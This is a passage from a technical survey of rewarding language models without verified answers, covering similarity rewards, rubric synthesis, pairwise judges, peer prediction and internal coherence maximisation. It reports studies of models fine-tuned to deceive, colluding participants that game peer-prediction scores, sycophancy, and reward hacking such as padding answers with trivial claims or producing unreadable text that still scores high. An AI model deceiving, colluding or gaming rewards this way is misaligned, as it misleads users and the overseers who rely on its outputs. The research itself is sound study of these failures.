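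### Similarity to the rest of the group

A program can score each pair of completions for similarity between 0 and 1, and reward each completion with its average similarity to the others:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(y_i, y_j).$$

| | A | B | C | D | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.53 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0 |
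| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 0.20 | −0.23 |

A's reward is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2)/3 = 0.57. Training would make A and B more likely and D, the only correct answer, less likely. If D had recommended butter too, the rewards would reflect only differences in wording. The same applies to style, so if three of four story openings describe rain on a window, the one that begins differently gets the lowest reward, however good it is.

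Picking the completion with the highest average, here A, is *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) selection. It comes from decision theory, which recommends the choice with the highest expected utility. The right answer is unknown, so samples from the model stand in for it:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,u(y, y')\,].$$

When the utility $u$ measures similarity, MBR picks the most central completion, or medoid (*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, 2024). If $u$ is 1 for matching final answers and 0 otherwise, a completion's average utility is its vote share. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that several other recent methods are also special cases of MBR.

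As a training objective, average similarity shares the vote share's weakness: any policy that always writes the same text for a prompt maximises it.

Only the similarity measure comes from outside the group of sampled answers. It is often an embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. The model has learned how similar sentences are, so it doesn't measure whether they are true.

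*Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) was an early attempt to train on minimum Bayes risk (MBR) scores. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred completion relative to a rejected one. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to translation and summarisation, using an embedding model to measure similarity. They sampled 64 completions per input, kept the largest cluster to remove off-topic ones, and scored the rest by average similarity. For DPO, they used the highest-scoring completion as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

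Across six Llama and Qwen models, 64 of 66 benchmark scores rose after training. Qwen-7B's German-to-English BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 16.4 to 20.2. Llama-8B, the best translator before training, gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points on each of the four languages, so some of the larger gains may have come from suppressing bad outputs. When Jiang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected completions, the models nearly always did worse than before training, so the direction of the preference mattered, unlike in some of Shao and colleagues' experiments with spurious rewards.

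Similarity was less reliable as a GRPO reward, with results varying noticeably between runs. Rewarding the size of a completion's meaning cluster gave steadier results. Jiang and colleagues attribute the variation to continuous scores, which impose a fine ranking on noisy data. In the burn example, GRPO would reinforce A more than B because A's score is 0.03 higher.

A judge model can replace the similarity measure. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used Prometheus-2-7B, which scores a completion from 1 to 5 based on the request, a scoring guide and a reference answer. Each of the other completions serves as the reference in turn. The researchers tested this method on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model compares answers to 805 requests with GPT-4's answers.

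Selecting among 30 completions this way raised the win rate of five Llama chat models by an average of 3.6 points over greedy decoding. Using the same judge without references raised it by 1.7 points, and using embedding similarity lowered it by 1.4. Wu and colleagues suggest that embeddings miss small differences between similar texts, a limitation that may matter less in translation, where the completions should all have the same content.

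They then trained two Llama 2 models on their highest- and lowest-scoring completions, using 12 completions for each of 3,000 new prompts per round.

| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, per cent | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Before DPO, with MBR selection among 30 completions | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| Three rounds of DPO, judge without references | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Three rounds of DPO, MBR scores | 8.9 | 15.3 |

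Training recovered much of the benefit of selection for the smaller model and exceeded it for the larger one, with only one completion per request. The judge has knowledge that an embedding model lacks, and may mark A down for recommending butter. But two of the three references for A also recommend butter, so they could mislead the judge.

### Consistency of individual claims

A long answer can mix true and false claims, so comparing whole texts measures accuracy only roughly. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) scored each claim separately. They used GPT-3.5 to split a biography into single claims and turn each into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays. Llama-1-7B answered each question 20 times, and the team grouped equivalent answers. A claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, and a biography's score was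 the average over its claims. The team then used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring biography in each pair.

The formula doesn't check whether the largest group agrees with the claim. If a biography puts Yo-Yo Ma's birth in 1951 and 18 of the 20 answers give 1955, the correct year, the false claim still scores 0.9, the same as if 18 answers had given 1951. The method therefore rewards a model for choosing topics on which its answers are consistent, and relies on consistent answers usually being right.

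Tian and colleagues also trained a version using a procedure that checked claims against Wikipedia. On biographies and medical questions, only that version both increased correct statements and reduced incorrect ones, though the consistency version nearly did both. The evaluation used the same Wikipedia-based procedure, which may have favoured the version trained on it.

Later work has added outside checks. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its reward on verified facts that the starting model already expresses, so a false claim should not count as knowledge just because the model repeats it consistently. Computing the reward does not require searching documents during training.

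Scoring only the claims a completion makes creates two further problems. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that a model can dilute its errors by adding true but trivial statements. If two of ten claims are false, the error rate is 20%, and adding ten true claims halves it without correcting either error. A model could also keep its error rate low by saying very little. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) adds a list of key points that the answer to each question should cover.

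### A reference synthesised from the group

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, combine the completions into a new answer instead of choosing one. Each training step has four stages:

1. The current policy writes eight completions.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads them, without the original question, and writes one answer that reconciles them.
3. The frozen copy turns this answer into a rubric of at least five yes-or-no criteria.
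4. GPT-4o checks every completion against every criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met.

A completion that meets four of five criteria earns 0.8. The team also penalised responses longer than 750 tokens to stop the model from earning rewards by writing longer answers.

Unlike majority voting, synthesis can produce an answer that only a minority of completions gave. On MATH-500, Qwen3 4B's synthesised answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of problems, and was right in 86% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, it was right even though all eight completions were wrong. Accuracy was 85% when the model was given eight completions and 80% when it was given one, so the benefit didn't come only from an extra attempt. Majority voting reached 81%.

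The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians. Jayalath and colleagues held out 500 for testing. The table shows scores out of 1, with standard errors of about 0.01.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Synthesised answer, no training | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Training with rubrics from the synthesised answer | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
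| Training with physicians' rubrics | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Training with a judge that checks equivalence to the synthesised answer | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on synthesised answers | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The model's own rubrics worked better than the physicians' for Gemma, equally well for Qwen and slightly worse for Llama. The standard errors reflect only the choice of test conversations, not the variation between training runs, so a gap of a few points may not be meaningful. The equivalence judge was a weak baseline because its instructions required strict equivalence, and two pieces of health advice are rarely equivalent.

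The trained models' lead over synthesis is also uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, synthesis without training scores 0.42, 0.44 and 0.35, which reduces the lead to one point for Gemma and three for Llama, and leaves the trained Qwen model one point behind. Even so, a trained model needs only one completion per question, while synthesis needs eight plus the combined answer.

In further experiments with Llama, rubrics written from the question alone raised the score from 0.29 to 0.34, which suggests that five of the nine points gained didn't depend on the other completions in the group. Using the completion with the lowest perplexity as the reference gave a score of 0.33. In a separate test without training, choosing the completion that the others best predicted did about as well as choosing one at random.

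GPT-4o judged the completions in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may be specific to how GPT-4o scores completions. When Jayalath and colleagues used other judges for training and Llama 3 70B for evaluation, training with an 8-billion-parameter judge gave a score of 0.48, and training with a 70-billion-parameter judge gave 0.54. These scores are not comparable with those in the table.

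Learning stopped once the completions converged. By the end of training, answers synthesized from the trained model's completions were only slightly better than the completions themselves. There were few disagreements left to reconcile, so the rubrics provided little training signal.

In the burn example, the synthesising model could identify D's advice as correct and adopt it. If all the completions recommended butter, the reference probably would too, and the rubric might then require it. GPT-4o has the medical knowledge to reject that advice, but it is instructed to decide whether an answer meets a criterion even if the criterion describes something undesirable. It also isn't given the question. That knowledge can affect the grade only through vague criteria, such as a requirement that the advice be accurate.

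In one of the paper's sample rubrics, the task was to write a hospital admission note about a stroke patient from findings the user supplied. The rubric required the note to list a statin among the medications and to record that the patient had no chest pain or recent falls, but the user had mentioned none of these. A note that invented these details would score higher than one that left them out.

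Synthesis probably won't correct a bland style either. The model is prompted to find common themes and write a unified response, so a rubric based on eight conventional stories would probably describe a conventional story.

### Rubrics that several models agree on

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between different models instead of between samples from one model. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question. A fourth model groups the criteria by meaning and keeps only those that all three proposed. This method brings in far more outside knowledge than *Compute as Teacher* does, and it should filter out errors that only one model makes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared by all three models would remain. The method also discards good criteria that only one or two models propose.

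They also changed the scoring so that the judge gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. Under a yes-or-no rubric, a false statement lowers the score no more than an omission does, so a model may meet more criteria by writing at length. With the new scoring, an answer with two correct points and one wrong one averages 1/3, the same as an answer with one correct point and two omissions. A yes-or-no rubric would give the first answer 2/3 and the second 1/3.

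Two medical experts rated criteria for 17 questions without knowing where the criteria came from. Both found 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. Nearly all the criteria in both sets were medically valid, so consensus seems to have removed irrelevant criteria more than false ones.

Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with rubrics from a single model raised its HealthBench-Hard score from 6.3 to between 23.6 and 26.0. Consensus rubrics raised it to 32.7, and three-way scoring to 36.4. But training with consensus rubrics and yes-or-no scoring cut the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 87.3 to 45.3, while single-model rubrics left it above 80.

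### Ranking completions within the group

A judge can also compare completions with each other, without a reference answer. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with *bootstrapped relative policy optimisation* (BRPO). BRPO samples 16 completions, picks one at random as a temporary reference, and has a judge compare the others with it. A completion gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't. BRPO skips the prompt if at least 13 of the 16 results are the same, because the reference was probably unusually strong or weak.

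Suppose the judge consistently ranks four stories in the order A, B, C, D. If B is the reference, A gets +1 while C and D get −1, but if D is the reference, the other three all get +1. Averaged over the possible references, the advantage of a completion that beats a fraction $w$ of the others is $2w - 1$, which is +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1 for A, B, C and D. BRPO therefore gives a noisy estimate of each completion's win rate with one comparison per completion.

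The outside information comes from human preferences. Jia and colleagues trained the judge on about 10,000 pairs of mostly Chinese texts, chosen from a larger set of human judgments. The judge was still weak. It agreed with people on 57.5% of pairs in a creative-writing test and 54.8% in a test of everyday writing, where guessing would give 50%. A conventional reward model, which scores one text at a time, agreed with people on 64.7% and 62.8%.

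The model trained with the weaker judge nevertheless wrote better. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B-Base. The in-house score comes from a separate reward model that closely tracked human judgments.

| Training | In-house score | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Conventional reward model with GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Pairwise judge with BRPO | 3.84 | 8.29 |

The model trained on the conventional reward ended up producing largely unreadable text, yet it received the highest score on WritingBench, a public benchmark that uses a judge model. The BRPO model's responses were 31% shorter, and the passages justifying or praising its own work were 86% shorter. However, the two runs used different judges as well as different algorithms, so the results don't isolate the effect of comparing completions within a group.

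The human evaluation covered 166 cases and compared versions trained from a fine-tuned model. The BRPO version beat that starting model in 47 cases, lost in 13 and tied in 106. Against the version trained on the conventional reward, it won in 28 cases, lost in 18 and tied in 120, and the gap between wins and losses could easily be due to chance.

The order and appearance of texts can also sway judges. Jia and colleagues trained their judge using examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which favoured the first text about 60% of the time. They showed their judge each pair in both orders during training, and its average preference for the first text settled near 50%. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained on open-ended prompts wrote longer answers. Controlling for length and formatting on another benchmark lowered their win rates by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking.

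Zhu and colleagues use comparisons only when all eight completions earn the same rubric reward, which would otherwise give no training signal. They split the group into four pairs, and a judge compares each pair in both orders. A win counts only if the same completion wins both times. Only 120 of about 3,400 pairs produced such a win, affecting 90 groups, or 0.6% of all the groups in training. The HealthBench-Hard score rose from 36.4 to 39.0, and the IFEval score rose from 44.4 to 74.7. The 30-point IFEval gain seems too large for so few groups to have caused, and with one training run per method, it may be mostly chance.

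*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares every completion with every other and uses each one's win rate as its reward. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, which applies a hand-written list of criteria. Eight completions require 28 comparisons per criterion. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, with the newest criterion getting half the total weight. When the researchers trained on a single criterion, performance on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

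They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction and had GPT-5.2 compare its stories with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Criteria | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | All at once | 57.5 |
| Absolute score | Added gradually | 55.7 |
| Win rate within the group | All at once | 69.6 |
| Win rate within the group | Added gradually | 73.9 |

Comparing answers within the group accounts for most of the improvement in fiction, but it mattered much less on HealthBench. There, the full method improved the score by 14.6%, while absolute scores with gradually added criteria improved it by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues explain that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to score without comparing answers. Their 13 health criteria also drew on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, so this experiment used outside medical knowledge.

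If the judge can identify the correct treatment for a burn, D can win all its comparisons despite being outnumbered three to one. But if the judge is a frozen copy of the policy, it may also prefer butter, and D would then lose. When every completion makes the same mistake, the comparisons depend on other qualities. The average win rate in a group is always one half, so eight bland stories receive the same total reward as eight excellent ones. The least bland story can still receive the highest reward if the judge and its criteria favour originality.

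In Motwani and colleagues' human evaluation, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the evidence that win rates work better than absolute scores comes from judge models.

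## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Rewards for agreement are highest when every completion gives the same answer, regardless of the question. Economists faced a similar problem when paying people for information that nobody could check, such as product reviews. Reviewers paid for matching one another could all agree to praise everything. *Peer prediction* instead pays each participant for how much their answer helps to predict someone else's. It comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape what self-interested participants do. An answer that everyone was certain to give earns nothing, because it doesn't help to predict anyone else's.

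### A two-answer example

The method needs a way to score predictions. Under the *logarithmic scoring rule*, a forecaster states a probability for each possible outcome, and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that happens. Honest forecasts score best on average. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of −0.61 from stating 70% and −0.76 from exaggerating to 90%.

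In peer prediction, one participant is the *source* and another is the *target*. An *expert* predicts the target's answer $A_t$ twice, without and then with the source's answer $A_s$. The source receives the improvement in the expert's score:

$$r_s = \log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

Suppose two models answer a true/false question. Each is equally likely to conclude "true" or "false", and they reach the same conclusion 80% of the time. If both report their conclusions, the source scores log(0.8/0.5) = +0.47 when they match and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 when they don't.

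| What the models report | Average reward for matching | Average peer-prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both report their conclusions | 0.8 | +0.19 |
| Both always answer "true" | 1 | 0 |
| Only the source always answers "true" | 0.5 | −0.22 |
| Both report the opposite of their conclusions | 0.8 | +0.19 |

In the second row, the expert already predicts with certainty that the target will answer "true", so the source's answer doesn't improve the prediction. In the third row, the expert still predicts as if answers were honest, and the source's answer misleads it half the time.

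The last row shows a gap in the method. Reversed answers carry as much information as honest ones, so an expert that accounts for the reversal gives them the same reward. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) argues that such strategies are unlikely in practice, because they require coordination and earn no higher reward than honesty. That is less reassuring when all the answers come from one policy, because they share its tendencies without having to coordinate.

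### Scoring language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several participant models answer a question, and a separate model, often much smaller, acts as the expert. For each source and target, the software takes three steps:

1. It shows the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with the source's answer.
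2. It computes the probability that the expert assigns to the answer the target actually wrote.
3. It repeats this without the source's answers and subtracts the second log-probability from the first.

Each participant's score is the sum of the scores it earns as a source, across all targets and experts. Four participants and one expert give 12 pairings per question. The published pseudo-code also pairs each answer with itself, but the proofs leave those pairings out. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers then become the preferred and rejected completions for DPO. Experts can also earn logarithmic scores for their own predictions, which would reward them for honesty too, but the experiments did not do this.

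### The incentive theorems

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honesty is each participant's best strategy when everyone else is honest. Qiu and colleagues adapt an existing theorem to show that peer prediction has this property when all participants and experts share a *prior*, a joint probability distribution over everyone's answers. In that case, no other equilibrium gives any participant or expert a higher average reward than honesty does.

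The proof rests on the fact that, under honest reporting, the source's expected reward is the mutual information between the two answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(A_t \mid A_s)}{P(A_t)}\right] = I(A_s; A_t).$$

Applying a fixed rule to an answer, such as always reversing it or always replacing it with "true", cannot add information about the target. However, the theorem concerns honesty, so a model that reaches a wrong conclusion should still report that conclusion.

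Models trained on different data won't share a prior, so a second theorem lets each participant and expert draw its own from a common population. It puts one limit, $I_0$, on how strongly one answer can bear on another, and a second, $L_0$, on how far two priors can disagree about an answer's probability, both measured in logarithms. It also averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm. With probability $1-\delta$, no participant can then gain more than $\epsilon$ by being dishonest alone, provided that the participants and the experts each number at least

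$$\frac{16\kappa}{\epsilon}\,\log\left(\frac{\kappa}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\kappa = I_0 + L_0$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. With $I_0 = L_0 = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a four-option question requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Free text of up to 1,023 characters would require about 1.6 million of each. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem gives a reason to expect larger pools to help but no guarantee at that scale. Neither theorem shows that training will reach the honest equilibrium.

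### Experiments with weak experts

Qiu and colleagues damaged Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, half of them held out. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one instructed to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The DPO training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on quality scores from a judge model, even a judge with 7 billion parameters.

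The same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can restore honesty, not that it adds ability. Because three of the four participants were honest, a reward for resembling the majority might have worked as well, but the experiment compared peer prediction only with judges.

A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could separate honest from deceptive answers by the same model. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often work out the target's answer without the source, while a weak expert depends more on it. A misleading source therefore harms the weak expert's prediction more and receives a lower score.

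The table shows how often, in per cent, the honest version of a model scored higher than the deceptive version.

| Expert | Mistral-7B answers | Qwen2.5-7B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74.4 | 80.3 |
| SmolLM-360M | 71.7 | 78.5 |

Small experts did well, but there is no steady trend with size, and one mid-sized expert favoured Qwen2.5-7B's deceptive answers.

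The scores tracked correctness less well than they tracked honesty. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge. Qiu and colleagues correctly note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are low even for good scores, but this doesn't explain a negative correlation. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method needs some labels.

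### Labels that predict one another across questions

Peer prediction compares answers to the same question. *Internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compares labels across many questions. The task is to label items true or false, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. For a set $D$ of items $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the method searches for the labels that maximise

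$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\bigr) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how well a pretrained model predicts each label given all the others. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

The search usually starts from eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the model's most probable label given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning Llama models on labels from three sources.

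| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

The first column uses the benchmarks' true labels for the first two tasks and crowdworkers' labels for Alpaca. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about as high on average as one trained with Anthropic's production human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on maths and coding.

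The search uses no outside labels, so the information must come from pretraining. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that coherence methods should work when the pretrained model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the true answers. Wen and colleagues built a case where they are not close, in which the better of two poems was whichever one mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can only bring out concepts that are already salient to the model.

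Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked information about the true labels, because its consistency rule forced answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. One obviously false answer could therefore reveal which others were false. Simpler methods, such as making the model's first guesses consistent and fine-tuning on them, nearly matched true labels on GSM8K and Alpaca with much less computation. ICM's good scores on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence that mutual predictability is useful.

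### Shared errors

A shared mistake can predict other answers as well as shared knowledge can. In the burn example, every completion but D recommends butter. Suppose the expert gives a butter answer a probability of 0.5 before reading any other answer, 0.7 after reading another butter answer, and 0.3 after reading D. Each butter completion scores an average of +0.05, and D scores −0.51. D would score higher only if its text helped the expert predict the others, perhaps by mentioning that many people wrongly use butter.

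That possibility is part of the intuition behind the method. In slides about their paper, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, although 3 seems obvious. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say 3, but people who say 3 are unlikely to predict the answer 4. The algorithm benefits from this asymmetry only if the expert can extract it from the source's answer.

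The *Bayesian Truth Serum*, an older form of peer prediction, uses this asymmetry by asking each participant to predict how the others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, and a second term rewards accurate predictions. If 30% of a group answer 4 and 70% answer 3, but everyone predicted 20% and 80%, then 4 scores log(0.3/0.2) = +0.41 and 3 scores log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. A correct minority answer can therefore win, which is impossible under a majority vote.

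Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this reward in GRPO with groups of 64 to train SmolLM3-3B on true/false questions paired with a user's opinion. The share of answers that changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These results come from one training run and a test set of only 100 questions. The reward also has the reversal problem, and Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model starting out close to honest. A unanimous group that predicts its own unanimity earns zero, but training still stalls there, as it does with agreement rewards. Two of their runs ended up in that state.

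Using models from different developers may not remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judge models from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider.

Coherence methods can fail in a similar way when a false pattern is more salient than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a method related to ICM that uses less compute and feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, the labels followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. They did not test ICM itself, but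 nothing obvious in its search would prevent the same failure, since labels that follow political leaning can be predictable without contradicting one another.

### Collusion

The incentive theorems cover only a participant who misreports alone. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives an example of a related mechanism with 100 participants in which a coalition of 40 gains by misreporting.

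Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher once they made up half the group. With SmolLM-360M, honest answers still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. They respond to the concern about collusion by noting that, with the small expert, a participant that switched to deception on its own did worse on average, regardless of how many others were deceptive. They found that small experts kept their advantage when the participants came from different model families, which they take as evidence that the method does more than reward similarity to a majority.

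They mainly suggest making the pool of participants large and diverse. The slides describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution, and the paper leaves guarantees against collusion to future work. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* offers a more specific defence against human workers who secretly copy from language models. It measures how much the workers' answers correlate after accounting for labels that the models produce. To use this in training, a developer would need to know where the shared errors came from.

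In ICM, which has no participants, giving every item the same label has an effect similar to collusion because each label is then easy to predict from the rest. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions and the repair step, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with every item labeled the same. The contradiction rule for Alpaca requires only that if reply A is better than B, B is not better than A. Reversing every label also satisfies this rule, so the method depends on the pretrained model assigning higher probability to the correct labels than to the reversed ones.

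## How accurate the substitute labels and rewards are

Every reward computed without a verifier depends on an assumption about which answers are correct, such as that the most common answer is usually right. Researchers test this assumption on questions with known answers, which they withhold during training and later use to check the substitutes. They can check the label for each question or the reward for each completion, and the measured accuracy can differ greatly between the two.

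### Labels, rewards and vote shares

*Label accuracy* is the share of prompts whose pseudo-label is correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of completions whose substitute reward equals the gold reward. For $N$ prompts with $G$ completions each,

$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}[\hat a(x) = a^*(x)], \qquad \text{reward accuracy} = \frac{1}{NG}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbf{1}[\hat r_i(x) = r_i(x)],$$

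where $\hat a$ is the pseudo-label, $a^*$ the correct answer, $\hat r_i$ the substitute reward and $r_i$ the gold reward.

A correct label gives every completion the right reward. A wrong label gives completions that match it a reward of 1 instead of 0, and correct completions a reward of 0 instead of 1. Reward accuracy on a prompt with a wrong label is $1 - v - c$, where $v$ is the label's vote share and $c$ is the share of completions that are correct. In the earlier example of 64 completions, 20 answered 204, which became the label, and 14 answered 113. If 113 is correct, reward accuracy is 1 − 34/64, or 47%. If no completion is correct, reward accuracy rises to 1 − 20/64, or 69%, even though the model did worse.

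Vote shares are *calibrated* if labels with 30% of the votes are right 30% of the time, labels with 80% are right 80% of the time, and so on. A developer who only wants to drop or down-weight close votes doesn't need calibration, as long as labels with larger vote shares are right more often.

All three measures require gold answers. Without them, a developer can still measure the vote share, the average majority-vote reward (which equals the vote share if every vote also counts in the average) and the entropy of the model's output. Zuo and colleagues use these to help choose which saved version of the model to keep. But in the AIME 2025 run described earlier, the vote share approached 100% while almost every label was wrong. A small set of prompts with known answers is a better check, if they resemble the other prompts. With 100 such prompts, the standard error on a label accuracy of 50%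 is five percentage points.

### High reward accuracy from wrong labels

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, label accuracy started at only 37%, but reward accuracy started at 92%. They explain the gap by a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly earns 0 because it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. The starting model's answers were scattered, with the most frequent one making up only 16.6% of its predictions, so most completions were wrong and didn't match the pseudo-label.

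The figures fit the formula above. All the reward errors come from the 63% of prompts with wrong labels. These errors make up 8% of all rewards, so $v + c$ averages about 13% on those prompts. During the run, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the rewards are a reliable foundation for learning. They also observe that a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes.

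That paradox is a reason to distrust reward accuracy as a measure. About 12.9% of the model's completions were correct before training, so giving every completion a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate but taught the model nothing. The majority vote was only five percentage points more accurate.

The vote's contribution is its rewards of 1, which were much less accurate than its rewards overall. If 12.9% of completions were correct and 16.6% earned a reward of 1, an error rate of 8% means that about 6% of completions were wrong but rewarded and 2% were correct but unrewarded. Roughly a third of the rewards of 1 therefore went to wrong completions. This is an estimate, partly because Zuo and colleagues measured the 12.9% at a lower sampling temperature than they used in training.

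Lucky hits also require many possible answers. On a true/false question, a wrong label makes every reward wrong, because any completion that disagrees with the label must be right. With four options, reward accuracy under a wrong label is at most two thirds, and only when the completions are split equally among the three wrong options. On AIME, 64 completions could give 64 different wrong answers. One would become the label, and reward accuracy would be 63/64, or 98%. High reward accuracy on AIME is therefore a poor guide to reward accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

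### Eight wrong completions

Suppose all eight completions for a prompt are wrong. Two give the same answer, and the other six all differ.

| Completions | Majority-vote reward | Gold reward | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two that agree | 1 | 0 | +0.75 | 0 |
| The other six | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

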